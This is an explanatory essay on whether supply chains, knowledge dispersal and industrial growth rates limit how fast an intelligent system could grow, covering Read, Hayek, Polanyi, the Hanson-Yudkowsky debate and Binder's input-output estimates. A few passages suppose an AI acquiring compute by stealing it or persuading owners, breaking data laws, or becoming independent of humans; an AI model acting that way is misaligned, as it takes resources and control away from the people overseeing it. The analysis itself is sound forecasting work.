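# Physical and informational limits on how fast an intelligent system could grow

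## What is the argument, and why does it start from a pencil?

To become far more capable than it is now, an intelligent system will need chips, the machines that make chips, electricity, buildings, and workers or robots with the skill to run them. The physical and informational limits on its growth come from how fast the world can supply these things. The subject draws on economics, which has long studied how industries depend on one another, and on a debate about artificial intelligence that goes back to the 1960s. Estimates of how much the limits matter vary widely. In the published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could keep their own population growing if every human died. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median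 is fifty years, and he allows a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

The older idea behind this dispute comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a machine better than itself. Its successors could do the same, and Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky later described the process as "cognitive reinvestment", in which the products of thinking go back into making a better thinker. The argument from interdependent production concerns how factories, which that description leaves out, would affect the speed of the process.

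### Read's essay

Leonard Read, an American free-market advocate, founded the Foundation for Economic Education in 1946. His *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) is narrated by an ordinary wooden pencil and begins by claiming that nobody on earth knows how to make one, although American factories were then making about one and a half billion pencils a year.

Most of the essay lists the materials and people needed to make a pencil. The wood is cedar from northern California and Oregon. To fell it, loggers need saws, trucks and rope, which require mined ore, refined steel and hemp. Read also counts the people who pick the loggers' coffee. A mill in San Leandro cuts the logs into slats less than a quarter of an inch thick and dries them in kilns. Its power comes from a hydroelectric dam, so he includes the men who poured the dam's concrete. The "lead" is graphite from Ceylon mixed with clay from Mississippi,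 baked for hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit and treated with a wax from Mexico. The graphite travels by ship, so he includes lighthouse keepers. The pencil also needs six coats of lacquer (made with castor beans), a brass ferrule (from mined zinc and copper) and an eraser whose working ingredient is rape-seed oil from the Dutch East Indies reacted with sulfur chloride.

Read concludes from the inventory that millions of people help make each pencil, and that none of them, including the president of the pencil company, contributes more than a tiny part of the know-how. He also concludes that no "master mind" directs the whole process. Most of these people contribute their small skill in exchange for other goods they want, rather than because they want a pencil, and the pencil results from these exchanges.

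Read was arguing against central direction of production. He uses the post office as his example. People see that no individual could organise a nation's mail and conclude, wrongly in his view, that only a government can. He made no claim about thinking machines. The essay mentions only one computing device, a "calculating machine", in a list of products harder to make than mail is to deliver.

Two features of the essay matter for later work built on the same observation. The first is that Read says nothing about speed. His enormous pencil chain works very well, and if anything his lesson is that such chains respond readily to demand when people leave them alone. The president of the company cannot mine graphite, but he can buy it. An intelligent system with money could do the same, so the essay by itself is nearly as good an argument for easy growth as for slow growth. (Whether a machine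 could hold the scattered knowledge that no person holds is a separate question.) The second is that "family tree" is a slightly misleading picture, because tracing a tree ends at its roots, while tracing inputs through an economy leads back to where it started. Steel mills need mining machinery, for example, and mining machinery needs steel. Economists record these loops in input-output tables. The loops make growth hard to speed up, because no industry in a loop can get very far ahead of the rest.

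### From pencils to machine intelligence

Nobody appears to have applied Read's essay by name to the growth of machine intelligence. Hackaday's *I, Integrated Circuit* comes close by extending the essay to chips, in a discussion of national self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The application to intelligent systems is therefore a reconstruction, though several writers have argued for large parts of it without using the pencil example.

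One early exchange concerned molecular manufacturing, the hoped-for technology of building goods atom by atom. In April 1999, Lyle Burkhead argued on a mailing list that a machine able to make anything, including itself, would amount to a whole industrial economy. Brown (1999), in *RE: Geniebusters*, replied that the complexity depends enormously on how the machine works. He thought a general-purpose fabricator in a sealed environment would be about as complex as one automated factory and would do away with the "whole ecology of different factories". Burkhead (1999), in another *RE: Geniebusters* message, replied with essentially Read's regress: the sealed environment comes from another factory, that factory is full of machines and computers, and a contractor put up the building.

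The economist Robin Hanson made the general case the same year in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). He argues that futurists share a bias towards expecting future technologies to be far more self-sufficient than anything in the modern economy, perhaps because human minds evolved in small tribes that supplied themselves. One example is the "local singularity", in which a small group, or a program that rewrites itself, improves so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. This would require a technology whose progress depends only on advances within itself, and he says the world has not yet seen one. He gives chip design as a counterexample, because smaller chips keep getting harder to design and designers keep succeeding only because a richer world can spend more on the problem.

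Hanson suspected that software would stay specialised and dependent on its context, and that nobody might bother to build a single broadly capable program for a long time. Cotra points out in her conversation with Lee that machines learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, through training on one very broad body of material. The division of labour within software therefore turned out weaker than Hanson thought. This doesn't affect his point about chips, which the argument now depends on.

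### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To become far more capable, the system needs more hardware or better hardware.
2. Hardware comes from industries that need one another's output.
3. Those industries expand at a pace that depends on flows of material, energy and information, and thinking alone cannot raise that pace at will.
4. So the system grows no faster than those industries do.

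The hardware in the first premise matters because it supplies compute, the amount of calculation available to train and run AI systems. But better software gets more out of the same chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates feedback through software, chip technology and chip production, and gives a rough estimate of how much each would add. It measures the gains in jumps like those from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, successive language models from OpenAI. If capability keeps rising with effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as it has recently, software would yield about four such jumps, chip technology two more, and chip production a further two to five. A system could therefore make between a third and a half of the whole gain without any new chips. This is an extrapolation, and the exact numbers are unreliable, but if it is even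 roughly right, the first premise fails for the early part of the growth and holds only later.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding replies to this by imagining that a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on better software. He argues that other bottlenecks, including hardware production and energy, would soon appear, and the task would become advancing the entire economy. A bottleneck is an input whose slow supply limits total output, however plentiful the other inputs are. Vinding is surely right that one would appear, but it might not appear soon enough to prevent four large jumps in capability.

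Burkhead and Brown were arguing about the second premise, that hardware has a long production chain. A production chain is all the industries whose outputs are needed, directly or indirectly, to make a product. Anyone who expects a compact machine that can make everything, including copies of itself, will reject this premise. Hanson concedes that such self-sufficiency is physically possible, and himself describes the living cell as a largely autonomous manufacturing plant. But he doubts that anyone would choose it, because specialisation makes people so much richer. That is a good reason to expect human firms to keep trading, but it applies less to a system with some reason to prefer independence to wealth. Cotra thinks such a system might skip the industrial route and develop small self-replicating machines modelled on biology. The second premise is true of every chip made today, and how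 long it stays true depends on when, if ever, such machines are built.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which rests partly on lead time, the time between ordering a machine, plant or part and having it in use. Lead times are long in heavy industry, but an industry with long lead times can still grow quickly if it builds enough at once. Suppose a plant takes three years to build. If the industry builds one new plant for every plant it already has, it doubles in three years; if it builds seven, it doubles three times in the same period. The premise therefore requires a limit on how much an industry can add in one round of building, as well as a long lead time. That limit comes from the other industries in the loop, which have to supply steel and machinery for seven plants at once.

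One objection to this premise is that an intelligent system would speed up the industries themselves. A reader's comment on the LessWrong discussion page *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky* argues that an AI would find it far easier to accelerate the processes around it by copying itself into them than by trying to bring humans up to speed. This is a fair answer where thinking is the slow step, but a furnace would still have to run at the same temperature for the same number of hours, however many copies of the system planned its work. Lee asks whether people are the bottleneck in chip factories at all, and whether a plant would run dramatically faster without them. Cotra mostly agrees that it would not. She expects automation to increase the number of plants instead, because skilled staff are scarce and companies could then build in more places. The disagreement then becomes about how fast factories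 can multiply, which can be measured.

History gives little support for reading the third premise as a fixed limit. By Hanson's figures, the world economy doubled about every two hundred thousand years before agriculture, about every thousand years between then and the industrial revolution, and about every fifteen years over the last century or so. The pace at which industries expand has thus changed twice, each time by a factor of well over fifty. New ways of producing things caused both changes, and developing them involved thinking, but also centuries and a great deal of trial.

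There is also a gap between the third and fourth steps that is unrelated to technology. A system that runs on one per cent of the world's compute can grow a hundredfold by buying or stealing the rest, or persuading its owners to hand it over, even if the chip industry does not grow. The industry's growth sets the system's growth only once the system has most of the existing compute. The fourth step is therefore safe as a claim about the long run, but it may be false for the first few years of a system that starts small.

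### A ceiling, a slow pace, or a dependence

People who accept some version of the argument often conclude that growth has a ceiling, that growth is slow, or that the system depends on others. These are different claims and need different evidence.

A ceiling is a level that the system can never pass. None of the premises implies one, since an industry that keeps doubling every fifteen years will eventually reach any size. A ceiling would have to come from something else, such as the finite size of the planet. Hanson accepts that familiar growth rates would fill the Earth, but over thousands or tens of thousands of years. Doubling every fifteen years for a thousand years gives 66 doublings, a factor of about a hundred billion billion, so this kind of ceiling is very high.

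Whether growth is slow is a question about doubling time, the time in which a growing quantity becomes twice as large. If the doubling time is *T*, then after a time *t* the quantity has grown by a factor of 2 raised to the power *t*/*T*. The results are easy to underestimate:

| Doubling time | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 10 years | 1.6-fold |
| 1 year | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1 month | 1 year | 4,096-fold |

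Cotra asks Lee to imagine robot production of 1,000 this year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. At that rate the running total passes a hundred million in the seventeenth year and a billion in the twentieth. Lee's own estimate, which he calls cautious, is that going from a working prototype to a hundred million or a billion good robots would take ten to twenty years. So Lee, the sceptic in this conversation, is describing growth close to yearly doubling, about fifteen times the pace of the world economy in Hanson's figures. The fourth step says only that a system can grow no faster than industry, so if industry itself came to double every year, the system could still grow a thousandfold in a decade.

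At the other extreme, some accounts of an intelligence explosion have capability reaching infinity at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, so any physical step with a minimum duration rules it out. But the same paper describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity, so ruling out the extreme case does not rule out very fast growth.

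Read's inventory most directly supports the conclusion that the system depends on others who could withhold something it needs. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In the conversation with Lee, she guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and she would like someone to work out the number properly and track how it falls. An AI system that depends wholly on people can still grow quickly, as long as they are willing to sell it what it needs.

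Needing other industries is also different from needing people. The essay *Ascended Economy?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that turns mining robots into steel. Each sells its product for money or for the other's product, and the two could form a stable loop that keeps growing whether or not anyone else wants steel or robots. The second premise fully holds for these companies because each needs the other's output, yet the loop includes no people. The essay leaves open whether a whole economy could become a closed loop like this.

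## Could one mind know and direct what no person can?

Read thought that no "master mind" could run the making of pencils, because nobody could know enough. If he was right, and the same is true of chips, an intelligent system could not take over its own production chain and run it faster, however clever it was. People have given different reasons why the knowledge is out of reach: there is far too much for one person to learn, most of it is held by people a planner has never met, and some of it nobody can put into words. The quantity is mainly a problem for human brains, but a machine with room for all of it might still have no way to get it.

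### Local knowledge and prices

The best-known version of the argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that nobody ever has all the data needed to find the best use of a society's resources. Economists had already shown on paper that the problem is a matter of logic for someone who knows what everybody wants and what resources exist, but that knowledge is scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Hayek grants that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he is more interested in humbler facts about particular times and places. One person knows that a machine is standing half idle, and another makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers.

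Hayek's industrial example is tin. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for it, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin without knowing which happened. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek compares them to engineers watching the hands of a few dials.

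Hayek's objection to central planners was practical. He wrote that a single mind with all the information might have found the same solution, though this was "just conceptually possible". Even that mind could not rework its whole plan after every small change. It would have to give each scarce resource a number for its importance and adjust quantities by those numbers, so a machine running an economy would probably keep something like prices inside its own calculations. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which restates his argument, distinguishes collecting local knowledge from reacting before it goes out of date. A fast machine has a large advantage in reacting but a much smaller one in collecting.

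Hayek also held that economic problems arise only because things change. If everything went on as before, one plan would work for years. His argument is therefore more of a problem for a system that grows quickly. In an economy that doubles every year, last year's records describe an economy half the size, with different shortages.

### Skill that nobody has written down

The man with the tramp steamers could explain what he knows if somebody asked him in time, but people also have tacit knowledge, which is skill they have not written down and often cannot. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot say how he does it. In Polanyi's account, people know some details only by relying on them while they attend to something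 else, and they lose their grasp of the whole when they turn to look at the details.

Polanyi had worked on industrial research and co-owned several patents, and he thought factories depended on the same kind of skill. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, quotes his example of steel. Steelmaking is highly developed and has a large written literature, yet Polanyi found that an "unspecifiable know-how" still affects how efficiently steel is made and how good it is. A company could therefore buy the same furnaces and manuals as its rival and still make worse steel.

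The economist Carl Benedikt Frey applies this to intelligent machines in a 2026 column for the Taipei Times. He writes that delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry Ford's factories because the knowledge they needed was in the routines, the order of the work and the daily problem-solving on the shop floor, which no blueprint contained. Toyota's production system was hard to copy for similar reasons. Frey concludes that greater intelligence does not automatically overcome this problem. That seems right, but the delegations went because they expected to learn something by watching, and a machine with cameras can also watch how a factory works.

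A machine may also need to learn each skill only once. A master steelworker has to train each apprentice from the beginning. A trained AI model may be no better than the steelworker at explaining what it does, but its owner can copy the whole model, including the skills it can't explain. The first model still needs a furnace to learn on, and its copies may need more practice at a plant with different equipment.

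### Planning with computers

Economists have argued about planning for a century, in the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises opened it in 1920 by arguing that without private ownership of factories and machines, they would have no genuine market prices, and planners would have no rational way to compare methods of production. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, and Hayek's essay was largely an answer to them. Later defenders of planning relied on computers. According to *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), even opponents now accept that computation "should not be an issue", and ordinary machine learning can help to forecast demand where consumption changes slowly. But Hayek also considered slow change the easy case. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning methods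 in a simulation where the planner sees only a noisy signal of demand, and acknowledges that the experiment does not yet include a common problem of discovery.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) make a stronger case for the machine, arguing that AI helps collect knowledge as well as calculate with it. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. As long as a manager cannot pass on her knowledge of her neighbourhood, in the model it is better for her to own the café, because she then gains more from learning what her customers like. If AI can record that knowledge and pass it on, the better arrangement depends on how much the cafés gain from being directed together.

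The model expresses this with two numbers. λ is the factor by which joint direction of both cafés multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the return that she could earn without headquarters. The parties divide profits by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each of them its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. Leaving out a term common to both arrangements, and taking the return from one café working with headquarters as the unit, her incentive is λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

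λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If the manager could earn half the return alone, joint direction would have to multiply it by more than two and a half, but if she could earn nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume, rather than show, that AI can make local knowledge transferable. They support the assumption with examples such as Walmart, where software working from detailed sales data may now reveal more about local customers than a shopkeeper knows. Shops produce such records as a by-product of selling things, but a skilled furnace operator's work leaves far fewer. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that much tacit knowledge sits at headquarters, for instance about marketing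 and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. AI could then make the local owners more independent. He also questions drawing conclusions about whole planned economies from a model of one firm. But he does not dispute that AI could make tacit knowledge easier to move, and this matters more for the speed of growth than who ends up in charge.

Another reason Hayek thought local knowledge would never reach a planner was that it "cannot enter into statistics". In Khaleej Times' *Would AI Enabled Communism Work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu takes this to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with dispersed information. That inference looks too quick. Hayek's complaint was that statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. A planning board had to use statistics because its members could not read millions of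 separate reports, but a machine can read them.

People still have to write down what they know or let the machine watch them. Frey objects that a proposal to put sensors, cameras and microphones everywhere assumes the people being watched would cooperate, and ignores politics and privacy law. A system willing to break the law would be less constrained by European data protection rules, but it would still need access to other people's factories.

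### Hanson and Yudkowsky on concentration

A system might need less of this knowledge if it could improve mostly on its own. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in late 2008, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected capability to grow across a trading economy, with many groups improving different parts. Yudkowsky thought it could concentrate in a single system that pulled far ahead of all others.

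Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He then looked at a real attempt. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for people who build tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have understood an important technology so early, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argues that good tools need more than a few key insights, and that "they also require thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

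Hanson also listed conditions that keep the winner of a technological race close to the rest. If firms buy inputs from one another, suppliers share in the winner's gains, and if information leaks, competitors copy what works. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier innovations.

Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better computer mouse makes an engineer a little faster but doesn't change the engineer's mind, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the mind doing the designing. He also argued that automating one step of manufacturing achieves little while people still control the others, because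 "you can't run at full speed" until they have all gone, so the large gain comes only when the system no longer needs people.

He also described three ways the technology might develop. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody pulls far ahead, even without sharing. It might be steeper, so that a leader wins through compound growth unless it shares. Or there might be cliffs, where one discovery lets its owner take over no matter what the others do. Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology in the intermediate case and AI among the cliffs. Hanson answered that a claim so far outside previous experience needed a very good argument, and that he had not yet seen one.

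The weakness in Hanson's case is that Engelbart is only one example, and people did all the thinking in it. Yudkowsky's case has a different weakness that matters more here. In one scenario that Hanson quotes, the first state to develop "researchers-on-a-chip" has only a day's lead, but within an hour the researchers may be running a hundred thousand times faster than humans, and after another hour a million times faster. Yudkowsky makes this conditional on full-scale nanotechnology already existing, so the scenario starts with the long production chain already gone. Without that assumption, any speed-up that needs new hardware has to wait for somebody to make the hardware.

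Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about factories. Yudkowsky expected automation to spread gradually, with operators supervising larger and larger systems until some operators were no longer needed. Hanson agreed, but said that a fully automated economy could still consist of specialists sending parts to one another. Yudkowsky pointed to computers, which at the time usually did their own hard calculations on general-purpose chips, even though sending data to a distant specialised machine cost very little. That comparison is weaker now, because people routinely send demanding work, including most use of the largest AI models, to distant data centres with specialised chips.

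### Intelligence as a property of the whole

Vinding goes further than Hanson and questions whether a single mind is the right thing to measure. He prefers a model in which the power to achieve goals belongs to the whole body of people, tools and machines, and individual thinking is one contributor among many. He rejects the model in which the thinking ability of individuals drives progress, so that a machine that thinks better than people would set off explosive growth.

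Vinding gives Intel as an example of a feedback loop that already exists. Its engineers use computers to design chips, which go into better computers. The company contributes to economic growth, but Vinding argues that the growth of such firms typically slows as they mature. His strongest argument is that if superhuman machines were enough for an explosion, we should have seen some sign of it by now. Machines have outperformed people for decades at calculation, heavy lifting and many manufacturing tasks, and have taken over more of the work each year, yet world economic growth has slowed since the 1960s.

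Yudkowsky's point about partial automation makes this evidence weaker than it looks. While any necessary step still depends on people, growth depends on how fast the supply of skilled people can rise, and each person takes about twenty years to raise and train. If machines took over the last such step, that limit could disappear suddenly, even if automating the earlier steps had made little difference. Vinding expects no such critical point, since machines take over tasks gradually and meet bottlenecks of their own. He may be right, but slow growth under partial automation does not establish how fast growth would be under full automation.

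### Buying and directing

A customer, like the president of Read's pencil company, can avoid most of the knowledge problem. Hayek's argument counts against a planner, but it also explains how a mere buyer can get so much from an economy it does not understand. If an intelligent system ordered chips and electricity in the ordinary way, rising prices would pass its demands on to miners who had never heard of it. (Whether their ability to refuse would protect people is a question about danger rather than speed.)

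A system that buys its inputs grows at the economy's pace once it can no longer get what it needs by outbidding other customers. As its orders become large, the scarcest input gets more expensive. The higher price leads other users to economise and makes a new mine worth opening, but the mine takes time to open. Paying for extra shifts and duplicate equipment can shorten the wait somewhat.

To go much faster, the system would have to change how its suppliers work, which would require knowing what they know. If it can copy itself, it could do this without becoming a central planner, by putting a copy at every plant to fill the role of Hayek's "man on the spot", to whom he wanted to leave decisions. One copy might run a mill and another a furnace, each learning the peculiarities of its own plant and dealing with the others through prices. This arrangement would be about as decentralised as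 the present one, so Hayek's case against a central board does not apply to it. The owners would have to let the copies in, and each copy would need some time to learn from the staff and equipment.

A system cannot buy knowledge that nobody has yet, or get it by watching people work. If no engineer knows how to make a better chip reliably, the system has to find out for itself. It can reason about which methods are likely to work, and perhaps rule out most of the bad ones, but it still has to try the rest on real equipment. How long that takes depends partly on the materials.

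## How fast could a whole chain of industries copy itself?

A system that already knows how to make something can make more of it without discovering anything, by building more of the same mines, mills and factories. How fast it can do so depends on how much each industry needs from the others. Economists have measured those needs since the 1930s, so a calculation of that speed can include the interdependence that Read described.

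### Leontief's tables

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method. An input-output table has a row and a column for every industry, and each column lists what one industry buys from the others to make a unit of its product. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns their answers into tables. Damon Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

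An invented economy with two industries shows how the tables handle loops. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.3 machines (as parts) and 0.1 units of energy. Making one unit of energy uses up 0.1 machines and 0.05 units of energy. Suppose an outside customer wants one machine. The industries have to make that machine, plus the 0.3 machines and 0.1 units of energy that go into it. Making those inputs takes another 0.1 machines, and the next round takes about 0.03. The total settles at 1.45 machines and 0.15 units of energy. Read's inventory of suppliers is also endless, but its total is still modest if each round is smaller than the last.

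### From purchases to a growth rate

Purchases alone do not give a growth rate, because an industry also needs equipment that it keeps. A power company uses up few machines in a year but cannot run without a very large plant. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into making more. In a slightly simplified form of the version Binder uses, the condition is

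(I − A)x = (g + d)Bx

where

- *x* is the list of yearly outputs, one number for each industry;
- *A* is the table of inputs used up per unit of output;
- *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged, so (I − A)x is what remains of each product after the industries have used up what they need;
- *B* is the table of capital, meaning the machines and buildings that each industry must have in place per unit of yearly output;
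- *d* is the share of capital that wears out in a year;
- *g* is the growth rate.

The left side is the surplus. On the right side, part of the surplus replaces worn-out capital and the rest becomes new capital. (Binder gives each kind of capital its own rate of wear, where this version has a single rate for everything.)

By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, the equation holds for only one mix of outputs in which every industry produces something. In that mix, all industries grow at the same rate and none has idle plant. If the economy starts with any other mix, some industries can't use all their plant until others catch up, so *g* is the fastest rate that the whole economy can sustain. Because growth is continuous, the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by *g*.

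To finish the invented example, suppose that all capital consists of machines. The machine industry needs 0.6 machines in place for each unit it makes in a year, and the energy industry needs 3.0. Wear is 7 per cent a year. If the economy makes 100 machines, the right mix also has 10.5 units of energy:

| | Machines | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Made in a year | 100 | 10.5 |
| Used up in making machines | 30 | 10 |
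| Used up in making energy | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Left over | 68.9 | 0 |

The two industries together hold 91.6 machines as capital. Of the 68.9 machines left over each year, 6.4 replace worn-out ones and 62.5 add to the capital. The capital therefore grows at a rate of 0.68 a year, so this economy doubles in 1.0 years.

If energy plants needed twice as much capital, the growth rate would fall to 0.49 per year and the doubling time would rise to 1.4 years. If they needed none, the growth rate would rise only to 1.08 per year, a doubling in about eight months, because machines would still have to make machines. Even large changes in the capital needed to expand one input therefore have moderate effects on the growth rate.

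An input that cannot grow has a much larger effect. If energy stays at 10.5 units, the machine industry cannot make more than 100 machines a year, and any extra capital goes unused. Growth then stops, no matter how productive the machine industry becomes. If energy can grow by only 3 per cent a year, the whole economy eventually grows by 3 per cent a year.

This result assumes fixed proportions, meaning that a product always needs the same amounts of each input and one input can't replace another. Economists measure how easily inputs can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity is zero under fixed proportions, but a scarce input holds back output whenever the elasticity is below 1. The economists Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 1 in their model of automation, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They call this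 effect "weak links". How easily real industries can replace scarce inputs is an empirical question.

An input-output table is good evidence about how much capital an industry needs to expand, but because it covers purchases in a single year, it is poor evidence about whether anyone could expand a particular input at all. Much of the disagreement about Binder's results comes from this difference.

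### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder has a doctorate in physics and works at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. He used the 2017 tables, the latest with full detail. They cover 402 industries, and his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), keeps the 398 that have a matching product category. He assumes full automation, where AI can do all the work people now do, including physical work through robots. He otherwise holds technology fixed, so the economy he models has no new inventions and no superintelligence.

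Robots and computers then become two more industries that supply the rest. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. He estimates that one server with eight AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers. How fast the economy doubles depends on how many hours its plants run:

| How plants run | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and compute cost ten times as much |
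|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Around the clock, with realistic stops | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of every week | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but by his own figures it would lengthen the doubling time by about 70 to 80 per cent. The rise may also be more than tenfold, because the server estimate rests on a guess at how much computation matches a human brain, and the plausible range for that number spans four orders of magnitude. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but it is more sensitive to the price of machine labour than Binder suggests.

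Today's economy grows far more slowly because it has little use for more factories without more workers to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder's economy makes its own workers and reinvests everything. Its output also shifts towards construction, which rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of the total, and machinery, which rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. Several other analyses that assume full automation reach similar growth rates, including *The Industrial Explosion* by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar.

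Construction lags slow growth. A factory's materials produce nothing while it is being built. In an economy that doubles in about ten months, materials tied up for two years could have doubled more than twice elsewhere. In the equation, a lag of τ years multiplies the capital requirement by e^(gτ), the factor by which the economy grows during the lag. In the invented economy, a one-year lag on every machine lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.6 years, and a two-year lag lengthens it to 2.1 years.

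*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of 1.5 years for the United States with plants running around the clock, assuming a lag of two years for buildings and six months for equipment. The two-year lag is pessimistic. Builders add materials gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time, and a two-year lag corresponds to buildings that take four years to finish. Most factories take one or two years, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder concludes that the economy would double in well under two years even with lags.

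Lags become more important as growth gets faster. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a single industry whose capital would grow at a rate *a* if new plant came into use immediately. With a lag of τ years, it grows at the rate *g* that satisfies

g = a·e^(−gτ).

With a lag of one year, the industry grows at a rate of 0.57 a year when *a* is 1 and 1.75 a year when *a* is 10, so making it ten times as productive makes it grow only about three times as fast. An intelligent system that found much better ways to use its factories would therefore increase its growth rate by a smaller factor than its productivity, unless it also found ways to build them sooner.

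People would also want to consume some of the output. Binder finds that if the economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the goods going to people would double every 20 months. After allowing for lags and costlier mining and fuel, a standard economic model of saving gives a doubling time of about 2.2 years. Binder expects competition between countries and between firms to keep reinvestment high, which seems plausible for rivals in an arms race but less certain for anyone else.

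### Building up from today's economy

These speeds assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has too many shops and offices for this purpose and too few machine-tool factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* roughly estimates the resulting delay with a simple model, in which investors put a fixed share of national income into a fully automated sector that also reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13 per cent, about what the country now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If the share is 0.1 per cent, doubling still takes only about twelve years, because the sector soon grows mostly from its own output.

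Binder then models the build-out in more detail, with 71 industries and a planner who chooses where to invest. The planner cannot cut anyone's present consumption. Machinery and metals double within months, since the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and each addition takes a great deal of capital. Binder treats their output as the best single measure of the economy's size:

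| Output of utilities | Plants run as now | Around the clock | Around the clock, half-year lag, half of income invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Four times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |

Investing more than about 70 per cent of income makes no difference, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster. Demolishing unneeded buildings for their parts would save a few months at most. If plants run around the clock and there are no lags, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth.

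The slow start greatly reduces growth over a decade. An economy that doubled every year from the beginning would grow a thousandfold. In the fastest build-out, with plants running around the clock and no lags, utilities reach eight times their present output after 4.9 years. If they then grew at the model's maximum rate, they would end the decade at about three hundred times today's output. With the half-year lag and half of income invested, they would reach about eleven times today's output, if later doublings took as long as the second. So assumptions about lags and saving that seem to have little effect on the doubling time can change the economy's size after ten years by a factor of nearly thirty.

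Both versions start with a mature set of automated techniques, which nobody has yet. In practice, automation would arrive piecemeal, and the first automated factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. But the economy may already be partly automated by the starting date. *The Industrial Explosion* describes an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, and argues that this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

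### Objections

Binder's forecast uses the production methods of 2017, which he argues makes its estimate of growth too low. Firms chose those methods when labour was expensive, and they include offices, canteens and drivers' cabs that a robot workforce would not need. Removing these brings the doubling time to about nine months, even with short construction lags. He also points out that, if labour were free, American industry's maximum growth rate would be less than half what it was in 1947. This is because firms have replaced workers with machinery and so need more capital for each unit of output. With cheap robot labour, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and less equipment could be a better choice than a modern one.

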